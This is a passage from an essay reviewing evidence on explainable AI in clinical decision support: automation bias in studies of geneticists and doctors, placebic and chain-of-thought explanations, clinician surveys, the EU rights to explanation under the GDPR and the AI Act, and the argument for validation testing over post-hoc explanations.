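For conversational systems, the format of an explanation seems to matter less than the system's reliability. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners difficult lung cases and a chatbot that explained its diagnoses through a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with key evidence highlighted. The format affected how long the doctors took and how much they trusted the system, but not how often they were right. The doctors were right 97.5% of the time when the chatbot was reliable and 95.5% when it made more mistakes. Because these scores were so close to 100%, the experiment had little chance of detecting a better format.

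He's insulin system raises a different concern, because doctors helped to shape its explanations. The method is related to Shapley values and also scores pairs of features. To find the scores, a program minimises, in simplified form,

$$\text{mismatch with the model} + \sum_k \lambda_k\,C_k(\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the list of scores, $C_k$ measures how badly they break a rule based on medical knowledge, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much that rule counts. Experts reviewed the explanations, and engineers adjusted the rules until the experts agreed that the results made medical sense. This should make the explanations more plausible. It could also make them less faithful. Some of the rules, for instance, concerned entries missing from the patient's record. If the model really raised a dose because an entry was missing, such a rule could remove the one item that would have alerted a doctor.

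### When the advice is wrong

Whether the AI is right has the clearest effect. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise five genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of children's faces. They chose the photographs so that their network got a third of them wrong. The geneticists answered, saw the network's probabilities, and answered again. Thirteen also saw heat maps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

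The researchers scored each change from wrong to right as +1, each change from right to wrong as −1, and everything else as 0. They scored confidence from −2 to +2.

| Average change | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, network right | +0.190 | +0.146 |
| Answers, network wrong | −0.213 | −0.205 |
| Confidence, network right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
| Confidence, network wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

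A score of −0.213 means that for every 100 answers, about 21 more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Explanations barely changed this figure. They may have made the geneticists more doubtful when the network was wrong, but not doubtful enough to keep their original answers. The differences in confidence are only suggestive because the groups were so small.

These geneticists showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. People often propose explanations as a remedy. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), the philosophers Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring cite one experiment in which explanations failed to reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, and another in which they reduced over-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues describe a study of doctors choosing antidepressants,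 in which explanations of wrong recommendations made the choices worse.

An empty explanation can still win trust. In an experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some users received "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information about the recommendation. They reported about as much trust as users who received real explanations. If a doctor trusts a system more just because it gives a reason, that trust will not fall when the system makes a mistake.

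Hatherley and colleagues recommend a remedy called cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them wait 30 seconds or commit to their own answer first. Committing to an answer may help, but it is not enough, because Sümer's geneticists and Jin's neurosurgeons had all given their own answers before they saw the network's, and many still abandoned correct ones or failed to spot the network's errors.

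### Deferring to written reasoning

Reasons in fluent prose might make people defer to a system even more than heat maps do. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought encourages this deference in two stages. First, phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system resemble a person who is thinking, and so something that could be entrusted with a judgement. Whether people then defer to it depends on whether they also believe it knows more than they do. Years of headlines about machines beating doctors encourage that belief.

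A patient has grounds to defer to a doctor, such as the doctor's training and experience. Lack and colleagues think a chain of thought makes a model seem similarly authoritative without such grounds. They want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, and they want AI training courses to warn against it.

The argument is plausible, but they did not test it in an experiment, and they acknowledge that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. Their advice seems too strong for medicine. If a model writes that a patient's potassium is high, a doctor can look up the result, whether or not it influenced the model. A written explanation can therefore be useful as a list of claims to check, but it becomes dangerous if the doctor takes it as proof that the model has already checked them.

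### What doctors and patients prefer

Clinicians say they want explanations. In the survey for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. The understanding they want may have little to do with a network's internal workings. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, and found that the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next.

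Explanations also do not reliably produce the trust that clinicians expect. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians trusted a system less when it showed how much each feature contributed than when it showed the Centor score, a simple checklist doctors already use for sore throats. They also trusted it less when it displayed its performance figures, although accuracy still improved. The sonographers' willingness to use such systems at work fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 during the study. Lower trust may be reasonable in someone who has just learned how a system works.

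A patient usually cannot check whether a heat map highlights the right part of a lung, and may care more about what the diagnosis means and why the doctor has changed it. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* tested explanations in a simulated illness that an AI system at first misdiagnosed. Explanations improved satisfaction mainly when the system revised its diagnosis, and made little difference before or after. A written rationale worked better with pictures and examples than alone.

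A patient's satisfaction is an even weaker test of an explanation than a doctor's. In Afolabi's study, lay people found one language model's answers the easiest to understand, but physicians rated that model the least accurate. Patients need someone, for now usually a doctor, to judge whether a clear explanation is also medically right.

### The legal right to an explanation

European law gives patients a narrower right to an explanation than many medical papers suggest. Chanda and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2024 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires every algorithmic decision to be interpretable by its users. Case C-203/22 concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in this position can demand an intelligible account of the procedure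 and principles used to produce the result from their data. A complex formula is not enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result, may be. This GDPR right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, so it will usually not apply if a doctor really makes the diagnosis. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part, and entitles those affected to an explanation of the AI system's role. But it applies only to the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems for emergency triage. Most diagnostic devices count as high-risk under a separate provision, for products already subject to safety laws, so Article 86 does not cover them. For these devices the Act relies on human oversight, which Strong and colleagues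 describe as designing systems so that people can monitor them and intervene. Jabbour's trial makes it hard to be confident that a doctor with a heat map provides enough oversight.

### Testing instead of explaining

If explanations often fail to expose mistakes, hospitals might do better to focus on testing. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come before explanation, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both because patients improved. Doctors have also adopted treatments because of a convincing theory, then abandoned them after trials showed they did not work.

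In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argue that an explanation of one output cannot assure a doctor that the output is right. The doctor has to decide what a highlighted area means, and tends to assume that the network relied on whatever the doctor sees there. They recommend instead testing a model thoroughly, both on new patients from the hospital where it was developed and on patients from elsewhere. They still consider explanations useful for finding faults in a model as a whole.

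Jabbour's age-biased model supports them. A developer could have exposed its fault by testing it on patients over 80 who did not have pneumonia. This test would have required no skill in reading heat maps and would have protected every later patient. The hundreds of clinicians in the trial had no option to run it.

Validation has limits too. It measures how often a model is wrong, but not for which patients, and it misses any shortcut that works at every test hospital. In their 2024 paper, Chanda and colleagues replied to Ghassemi that validation is important, but that doctors also need explanations they can interpret to justify their trust. Their own results show only that such explanations increase trust, and the modest gain in accuracy came in the later study.

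In a fuller defence, Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a network does, but argue that an approximation can still be useful. Scientists, for example, learn a great deal from models that are not literally true. In one experiment they cite, explanations helped people predict how a system's output would change when its input changed. A doctor who can do this has some practical understanding of the system and can judge how much weight to give its advice. They also cite Senoner's results with radiologists as evidence that explanations can make diagnoses more accurate, but acknowledge that researchers still need to find out when this happens.

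Hatherley and colleagues' third claim is that explanations help doctors justify decisions to patients. This is less convincing when the explanations may be unfaithful. In their own example, a manager turns down a project, citing a lack of money, but really fears losing influence. Lack of money may be a good justification, but it is a poor guide to what the manager will do if money becomes available. Similarly, suppose a doctor tells a patient that the network diagnosed pneumonia because of a shadow on the lung, when the diagnosis actually depended on the patient's age. The network will still diagnose pneumonia after the shadow clears.

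Hatherley and colleagues would therefore combine post-hoc explanations with information about who designed the system, what data they used, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. Ghassemi and colleagues want validation to provide most of that information. The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, and their remaining disagreement is largely an empirical one about whether a particular explanation helps particular doctors reject wrong advice. Hatherley and colleagues also repeat the charge of a double standard, since doctors' explanations can also be biased and make people overconfident. That is a fair reply to anyone who would ban imperfect explanations, but it gives a hospital no reason to expect that adding them will make its doctors more accurate. The hospital can find that out only by testing the doctors and the system together, with some of the system's advice wrong.
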